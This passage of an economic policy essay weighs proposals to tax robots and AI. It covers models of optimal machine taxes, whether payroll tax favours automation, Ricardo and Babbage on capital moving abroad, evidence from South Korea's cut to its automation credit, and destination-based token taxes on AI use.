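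The same method gives a tariff on Chinese imports of only about 0.07 per cent. Robots and Chinese imports affected relative wages by similar amounts, but Americans spent far less on robots, so each dollar spent on them did more to widen pay gaps. Summers compared Gates's tax to protectionism, and these results partly support the comparison, since the same reasoning applies to robots and imports. The results also suggest that the case for a tax can weaken as machines spread. Costinot and Werning show that, in a simplified economy, the best tax falls as machines improve, even while inequality rises.

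A government that cannot change its income tax might want a much larger machine tax. In one simulation with the income tax fixed at a flat 27 per cent, the best policy ranges from an 11 per cent subsidy for machines to a 126 per cent tax, depending on how much the government cares about the poorest. When the government can also choose the income tax, the best machine tax ranges only from zero to 5.4 per cent. But the extra benefit from the large machine taxes is tiny compared with the benefit of reforming the income tax, so a heavy robot tax would achieve little where income tax reform is politically impossible.

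### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In both of these models, the government gives up some output to make incomes more equal. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that even a government with no interest in equality should slow automation. Their argument gives the state a reason to ensure that inventions arrive gradually enough to limit the harm, as Ricardo expected they would.

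A worker displaced by a machine loses income at first and recovers some of it after retraining or finding another job. In the meantime, the worker often cannot borrow against those later earnings. The firm weighs present costs against future profits at the market interest rate, which does not reflect how badly the displaced worker needs money now. Displaced workers bear their losses early, but much of the gain from automation comes later, once they have moved to jobs where they are more productive. Slower automation gives them more income in the years when they need it most.

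In the basic model, a tax on automation combined with measures that influence how fast workers change jobs can make displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. In the version fitted to the American economy, the tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, but other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent, for an overall gain of 0.20 per cent.

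Governments could instead pay displaced workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi agree that well-targeted payments could in theory do better than the tax, but they doubt that governments can identify the right people and pay them enough. They calculate that matching the tax's benefit would take about $20,000 for the average displaced worker, and that the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. But that budget is a political choice, and slowing automation through a tax also has a cost, even if it never appears in a budget.

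### How far the estimates apply to AI

None of these models was fitted to data on current AI. Rebelo and colleagues used data on the pay and number of routine workers in the United States from 1987 to 2017, Costinot and Werning used data on industrial robots, and Beraja and Zorzi used data on occupational wages since 1980.

These models' conclusions may not hold for AI. In the first model, young people can move into non-routine work, where machines make them more productive, but AI can now do much of that work too. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language-processing AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily, and this weakens their own argument for a tax. If AI reduced high salaries most, it would narrow pay gaps, and Costinot and Werning's formula would then imply a subsidy.

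The estimates are also far below what Gates has in mind. A $7,650 payroll tax on a $5,000 AI service is a rate of 153 per cent. Only the simulation with a fixed income tax comes near that rate, and only for a government that cares only about the poorest. Casar's starting rates of 2 and 3 per cent are closer to the models' estimates, though they apply to AI services and not to the purchase of machines.

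Even small changes in tax seem to affect what firms buy. South Korea cut its tax credit for automation at large firms from 7 to 3 per cent in 2018. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes robot taxes, cites a 2025 study by Hotmann and colleagues which found that the affected industries installed fewer robots after the cut. This supports the assumption that a tax of a few per cent slows adoption, but we cannot tell from it whether Koreans were better off as a result.

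### Does the tax system already favour machines?

A robot tax would be easier to defend if existing taxes already pushed firms towards machines, as Gates believes, because it might correct a distortion instead of creating one. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated an effective tax rate of about 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment and software, down from about 10 per cent on equipment and software before the 2017 tax reform.

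Payroll tax could lead an employer to replace a worker with a machine even when the machine costs more than the worker's salary. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and the employer pays another $7,650 in payroll tax. A machine that did the same work for $105,000 would save the employer $2,650.

| | Cost of the worker | Cost of the machine | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present payroll tax | $107,650 | $105,000 | Machine |
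| With a $3,000 robot tax | $107,650 | $108,000 | Worker |
| With employer payroll tax cut to 4% | $104,000 | $105,000 | Worker |

At present the firm saves $2,650 by automating, but the government loses $7,650, so together they are $5,000 worse off. If the wage measures what the worker could produce elsewhere, this is a real waste, because the country has used $105,000 of resources to free labour worth $100,000. Cutting the payroll tax, the kind of remedy Maxwell came to prefer, prevents this waste as effectively as a robot tax does.

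Firms deduct wages immediately, just as they do expensed machines, so expensing does not create this gap. With a corporate tax of 21 per cent, full deductions reduce the cost of the worker to $85,044 and the cost of the machine to $82,950. The machine is still cheaper, but without payroll tax the worker would cost $79,000 and the firm would keep the worker. Some capital is treated less favourably than wages. Muresianu notes in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that firms still have to spread their deductions for most long-lived assets over many years, which makes those deductions worth less.

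In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a reply from the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) accepts that employers still pay payroll tax on workers but not on machines. He argues that this does not penalise hiring, because economists generally think employers pass the tax on to workers through lower pay. If he is right, abolishing the tax in the example would eventually raise the wage to $107,650, and the firm would still buy the machine.

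Replacing the worker with a robot might also benefit the country. If the worker's next employer would pay payroll tax too, that employer must expect the worker to produce at least $107,650, so the country gains by moving the worker there at a cost of $105,000. The $5,000 waste arises when the displaced worker's best alternative is untaxed work, such as unpaid care at home, and it is larger if the worker finds nothing useful to do. So the payroll tax argument for taxing robots is strongest if Gates is right that displaced workers will struggle to find other jobs.

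Michel also rejects the comparison of 25 and 5 per cent. He attributes the low capital figure mainly to mishandled timing of deductions. Consider a machine that costs $100 and brings in $110 a year later. With expensing and a 21 per cent tax, the firm in effect invests $79 and keeps $86.90, the same 10 per cent return it would earn without the tax. The tax doesn't reduce this ordinary return, but it does take a share of any profit above it. Michel considers this correct because people invest out of already-taxed wages. He cites estimates that the average federal tax on labour is 17 per cent, while average effective rates on investment are mostly between the mid-20s and mid-30s.

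Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that capital income is taxed more lightly than labour. Their suggestions include higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, but they too oppose a special tax on AI. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, also favour taxing capital, at least from the workers' point of view. In their model, workers deciding by majority vote would in the long run tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income.

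### Taxing AI when consumers buy it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, apply production efficiency to AI. They would tax AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot delivery, and exempt the AI that businesses use in production. For now they would avoid taxes on robots and computing power. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company that stands to benefit from such an exemption, though he and Lockwood say it had no input into their analysis.

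The exemption is meant to stop taxes from piling up. If a software company pays a token tax on the AI in its product, and a bank pays the tax again when it uses that product, the bank's customers end up paying both. The total tax then depends on how many firms were involved as well as how much AI they used. Casar's token tax has no general exemption for business customers, so it could pile up this way.

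But a firm that replaced its staff with AI would pay nothing extra under this plan, so the plan would not slow displacement or tax machines and workers equally. Its main purpose is to raise revenue. Korinek and Lockwood say that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, and they expect that share to shrink. They recognise that consumption taxes can weigh most heavily on the poor, and suggest higher rates for people who spend more.

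The need for new revenue is less certain than they suggest. Gordon and Patel cite projections by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, and most of all when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. After three decades, federal debt is 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP lower than it would be without AI. Debt still rises in every scenario, so the government would need more revenue anyway, but AI would not be the cause.

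Korinek and Lockwood's exemption also gives up the benefits of a small machine tax in the three models. Those benefits are modest, at about 0.2 per cent of consumption in each of the two models that include an estimate of the tax's overall effect. The models don't include the cost of deciding what counts as a robot, which could easily use up much of that gain.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice would change if AI systems began to run companies by themselves and put nearly all the proceeds into more data centres and power plants. People would then consume little of what the economy produced, so a consumption tax would raise little. Governments might have to tax the resources the AI systems accumulated, at a rate that depended on how willing people were to postpone consumption. Korinek and Lockwood do not propose this tax today, but they want governments to keep the option open. Muresianu dismisses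 such scenarios as science fiction and no basis for tax reform, though he too wants the United States to rely more on consumption taxes.

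## Would capital move abroad?

The models that support a small robot tax do not estimate how much capital it would drive abroad. Ricardo thought the loss of capital would hurt workers more than the machines themselves would.

### How much would have to leave

In Ricardo's example, the machine would eliminate £7,500 of £13,000 in wages, or about 58 per cent. A ban would reduce wages by more than the machine would only if more than that share of the capital went abroad. This suggests that, at first, a ban protects wages as long as the share of capital that leaves is smaller than the share of wages the machines would have eliminated.

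The threshold falls over time if Ricardo was right that machines make it easier to save. Suppose cheaper goods let the owner save an extra £500 a year, and he spends it all on hiring.

| Years of extra saving | Wages with the machine | Share of capital that must leave before a ban lowers wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £5,500 | 58% |
| 5 | £8,000 | 38% |
| 10 | £10,500 | 19% |
| 15 | £13,000 | 0% |

Ricardo expected owners to put a growing share of new capital into machines, which would make the recovery slower than this. Cheaper goods also help workers directly. If machines made everything workers buy 10 per cent cheaper, £5,500 would buy what £6,111 bought before, and the first-year threshold would be 53 per cent.

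The result is different if the tax is too low to keep the machine out. Suppose the owner installs the £7,500 machine and pays 5 per cent of its value each year. The government collects £375, and if it spends all of that on hiring people, total wages are £5,875 instead of £5,500. Workers would then be worse off than with no tax if just over 6 per cent of the capital left. A low tax gives owners less reason to leave, but it also helps workers less, so a smaller loss of capital would cancel the benefit.

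### Ricardo on the reluctance of capital

In his chapter on machinery, Ricardo wrote as if capital that could not earn the most at home would go abroad. But in his chapter on foreign trade, in the same book, he argued that English capital would not necessarily follow higher profits to Holland, Spain or Russia, though it would quickly move from London to Yorkshire if profits were higher there. He wrote that owners feared for property they could not watch over and disliked leaving home to live under a strange government and new laws, so most were content with a lower profit in their own country. He called these "feelings, which I should be sorry to see weakened".

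Ricardo's theory of trade depended on capitalists' reluctance to move their capital abroad. In his example, the wine takes the labour of 80 men in Portugal and 120 in England, and the cloth takes 90 in Portugal and 100 in England. He observed that English capitalists would gain by moving their capital to Portugal and making both goods there. England goes on making cloth and trading it for wine because those capitalists mostly keep their capital at home.

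The two chapters are consistent if owners' reluctance to move capital abroad has a limit. An owner who accepts 8 per cent at home when he could get 10 per cent abroad might not accept 4. While a machine was new and very profitable, a ban might well cost an owner enough to overcome his attachment to home, but the gap between profits at home and abroad would be smaller once competitors had caught up. Together, the chapters support Ricardo's case against a ban more strongly than a case against a tax of a few per cent.

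The law also made it harder to move production abroad. In 1821 Britain prohibited the export of most machinery, and skilled workmen could not legally go abroad to work. An owner could take his money to France but not his power looms or the mechanics who understood them. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, wrote in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that these laws did not work well. Workmen left in disguise, and the fear of punishment mainly deterred them from coming back. Since some kinds of machine could be exported legally, smugglers could get the forbidden kinds out too. Parliament repealed the ban on workmen leaving in 1824.

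Even so, a mill abroad was at a disadvantage. London machine-makers charged foreign customers 5 to 25 per cent more, partly because they had to send out a good workman who might not return. Witnesses told a Commons committee that continental manufacturers would lag behind Britain's even with the same machines, because they lacked Britain's skills, capital and organisation.

Babbage did give one example of machines moving to escape opposition, though only within England. The Luddites drove many lace frames out of Nottinghamshire, and the frames' owners set up in Devon. He warned workers that the damage would go beyond the jobs lost, because a successful factory in a new district would encourage others to open there and compete with the old district. This adds to Ricardo's argument, which counts only the capital that leaves.

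The lace trade did not leave Nottingham. According to figures Babbage printed, about 400 of the country's 4,500 lace-net machines were in the Devon towns of Tiverton and Barnstaple, and more than 2,000 were in and around Nottingham. He also pointed out that lace machines were among the easiest to move, while steam engines had to be taken to pieces.

### How investment responds to taxes now

Capital moves between countries far more easily today, but taxes are only one influence on where it goes. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, cites reviews that find companies care more about other features of a location. The estimated effect of tax also shrinks once researchers account for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

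Taxes strongly affect how much companies invest. Braun cites a study by Zwick and Mahon of a tax break that let American firms deduct more of an asset's cost immediately. Raising the immediate deduction by 20 percentage points increased investment in the eligible assets by 10 to 17 per cent. But such figures look the same whether a company cancels a machine or buys it for a foreign factory, and only the second is what Ricardo feared.

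South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. In 2017 its government announced a cut in the tax credit for companies buying automation equipment. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported that the move might slow automation. In 2018 the credit fell from 5 to 3 per cent of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 per cent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 per cent credit. (ITIF describes the change as a cut from 7 to 3 per cent for large firms, which does not match these rates.) For an affected firm, the cut worked like a 2 per cent tax on a new robot.

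Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, compared firms and industries that the cut affected with those it did not, using data from 2014 to 2021. Braun's dissertation contains a fuller version of the study, with these results:

- Korean industries installed about 30 per cent fewer robots a year than the same industries in Japan, relative to the difference before the reform. A second way of estimating this gave a fall too, but not a statistically significant one.
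- Affected firms reduced their investment in fixed assets by nearly 3 per cent of their total assets, compared with similar small firms. Average investment in the sample was only 6 per cent.
- Employment at affected firms did not change significantly on average. It rose by about 4 per cent at firms with easy access to finance, which kept up their total investment. Firms short of finance cut investment and hired nobody extra.

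The fall in investment is surprisingly large for a 2 per cent change in price. The same government also cut credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research, so the automation credit may not explain the whole fall. Employment did not fall, however, which matters more for Ricardo's argument. If the affected firms had moved much of their production abroad, they would probably have needed fewer workers in Korea.

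This evidence is indirect, though, because the study used the Korean companies' accounts without those of their foreign subsidiaries. It could not show whether firms installed robots in Vietnam, for example, instead of in Korea. The researchers also left out firms with operating profits above 300 billion won (about $230 million), which are the most likely to have factories abroad, because their corporate tax rate changed in the same year. South Korea also had more robots per worker than any other country, so its firms may have been giving up the least useful ones.

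No study seems to have measured how much production a robot tax sends abroad. There is a theoretical reason to expect some, even if owners don't move to avoid the tax itself. In the model in *The Effects of Robotization on Foreign Direct Investment* (Hong, Kim and Yoon, 2022), more robots make it cheaper to carry out tasks at home, so companies keep more tasks there. A tax that made robots more expensive would have the opposite effect. If a firm in a high-wage country cannot afford to automate a task, it may send the task to a lower-wage country instead of hiring someone locally.

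### Whether capital at home still employs people

Ricardo's case against exporting capital rests on his belief that machines always need people to make and operate them. The less true this is, the less workers lose when the machines go abroad. Under the rule above, if a machine would eliminate every job in a factory, banning it would leave wages there no lower than allowing it, even if all the factory's capital moved abroad, because the machine would have eliminated those wages anyway.

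Robots have not come close to that so far. The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports on a Bank of Korea institute paper, which found that Korean companies with robots employed about 2 per cent fewer people than those without, while companies that adopted AI employed more. If keeping robots out saved only 2 per cent of jobs, the gain would be cancelled if little more than 2 per cent of capital left. This is a rough comparison, since companies that buy robots differ in other ways and may take work from rivals that don't. Still, Ricardo's warning applies best to machines that replace few workers, and least to the extreme automation that most alarms supporters of a robot tax.

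Making machines also employs people, but not necessarily in the country that uses the machines. A country that imports its robots gets no manufacturing jobs from buying them. A data centre provides work for builders but needs few people once it is running.

When a fully automated factory leaves, the country still loses the taxes on its profits and property, which could help support people who have no wages. The loss depends on how much tax the factory was paying. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that American states already exempt data centres from sales taxes and reduce their property taxes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not yet profitable. A state that gives up most of the tax on data centres to attract them loses little revenue if one goes elsewhere.

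### Taxing AI where people use it

Governments charge source-based taxes where production takes place, and destination-based taxes where people use the product. A robot tax is source-based, so a carmaker can avoid it by building cars in another country and shipping them back. A tax on data centres has the same weakness, and AI services cost almost nothing to deliver across borders. Existing data centres would probably stay, since their owners have already paid for the buildings, but companies could build new ones abroad and serve the same customers.

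Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax to deal with this. An AI company would add a percentage of the price of tokens to each customer's bill and pay it to the government of the country where the customer is. A company that served Greek customers from a data centre in a tax haven would owe Greece as much as one that served them from Athens, so moving would not reduce its token tax. Countries with no AI companies of their own would also get some revenue.

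Critics reply that a token tax would drive away customers instead. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarises David Friedman's reply to a proposal from the investor Mark Cuban. Friedman thinks a tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because American businesses would send their work abroad. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, made the same complaint.

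This is a good objection to a tax on domestic providers alone, but Irwin and colleagues want to tax foreign providers on the same terms. Such a tax would be hard to enforce. They propose that the cloud company running the model check the number of tokens and report it to the government. If the company could not verify the count, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the last of these methods is possible now. A foreign cloud company may also refuse to help. A government can threaten to shut a large provider out of its market, but it would struggle to find every small one.

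Businesses could also download a model and run it on their own computers, so nobody would bill them for using it. Irwin and colleagues call this a core issue for their plan. They suggest research into an international register of advanced AI chips, and into chips that can report how they are being used, but they don't present either as something a tax office could adopt now.

They also consider whether AI companies would move their headquarters. They accept that high taxes influence where innovative firms settle, though the study they cite is about where inventors move. In response, they suggest exempting smaller firms and waiting until AI profits are very large, which would soften or delay the tax. Their own design offers a better answer, because a company would owe the same tax on its Greek customers wherever it has its headquarters.

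### What happens to business use

Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use in production. The exemption removes most of the danger of capital flight, because neither the AI company nor the business using its service can cut the tax by moving. It also makes self-hosting much less of a problem, since a business that ran its own model for its own work would owe nothing anyway.

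But a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay nothing extra, as under Korinek and Lockwood's plan. That conflicts with Irwin and colleagues' own view. They count the token tax as a robot tax, and they think robot taxes should remove the incentive to choose AI over human workers. Gates wants his token tax to slow the replacement of workers, so it would have to cover business use.

Once it does, a destination-based tax loses much of its advantage. A business uses AI where it produces, so a tax on its use of AI is a tax on production. An insurer that handles claims with AI could move its claims department abroad and still sell the same policies at home.

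Exporters would be at a disadvantage even if they stayed. If AI accounts for $1 million of a firm's $10 million in costs, a 10 per cent token tax raises its total costs by 1 per cent, and a foreign competitor does not pay the tax. This is Ricardo's argument from trade. The effect is small here, but it grows as AI takes over more of the work.

A government could refund the tax on exports, as countries do with value-added tax, and tax imports according to how much AI was used to make them. But the refund would remove the incentive the tax gives exporters to keep workers, and customs officers cannot tell how much AI went into a shirt or an insurance policy.

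| Tax | Can producers avoid it by moving? | Does it discourage replacing workers? | Does it raise exporters' costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax on employers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on data centres | Yes, especially new ones | A little, if AI prices rise | A little, if AI prices rise |
| Token tax, business use exempt | No | No | No |
| Token tax, business use included | AI companies no, their business customers yes | Yes | Yes |

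A government acting alone can protect itself from capital flight or make employers pay more for replacing people, but doing both with one tax is hard.

### Acting together

If every country taxed robots at the same rate, employers could not avoid the tax by moving abroad, and exporters would face the same tax as their competitors. But each country would gain by not joining them, because the more countries taxed robots, the more factories a country without the tax could attract. American states already compete for data centres in this way, although they share a federal government that could stop them.

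A token tax on consumers needs much less agreement between countries, because each can charge it whatever its neighbours do. The obstacle is retaliation. Most of the largest AI companies are American or Chinese, and Irwin and colleagues expect both governments to resist taxes on them. They point to the digital services taxes that several European countries imposed on large internet companies. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to repeal those taxes. Such tariffs would hurt exporters that had nothing to do with AI.

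Irwin and colleagues suggest that a "coalition of the willing" could resist such threats better than a single country. They note that the European Union passed its data protection and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU is too large a market for AI companies to abandon. But a coalition of that size would be enough only if the tax fell on consumers. If it also fell on business use, members' exporters would still have to compete with American and Chinese firms that did not pay it.
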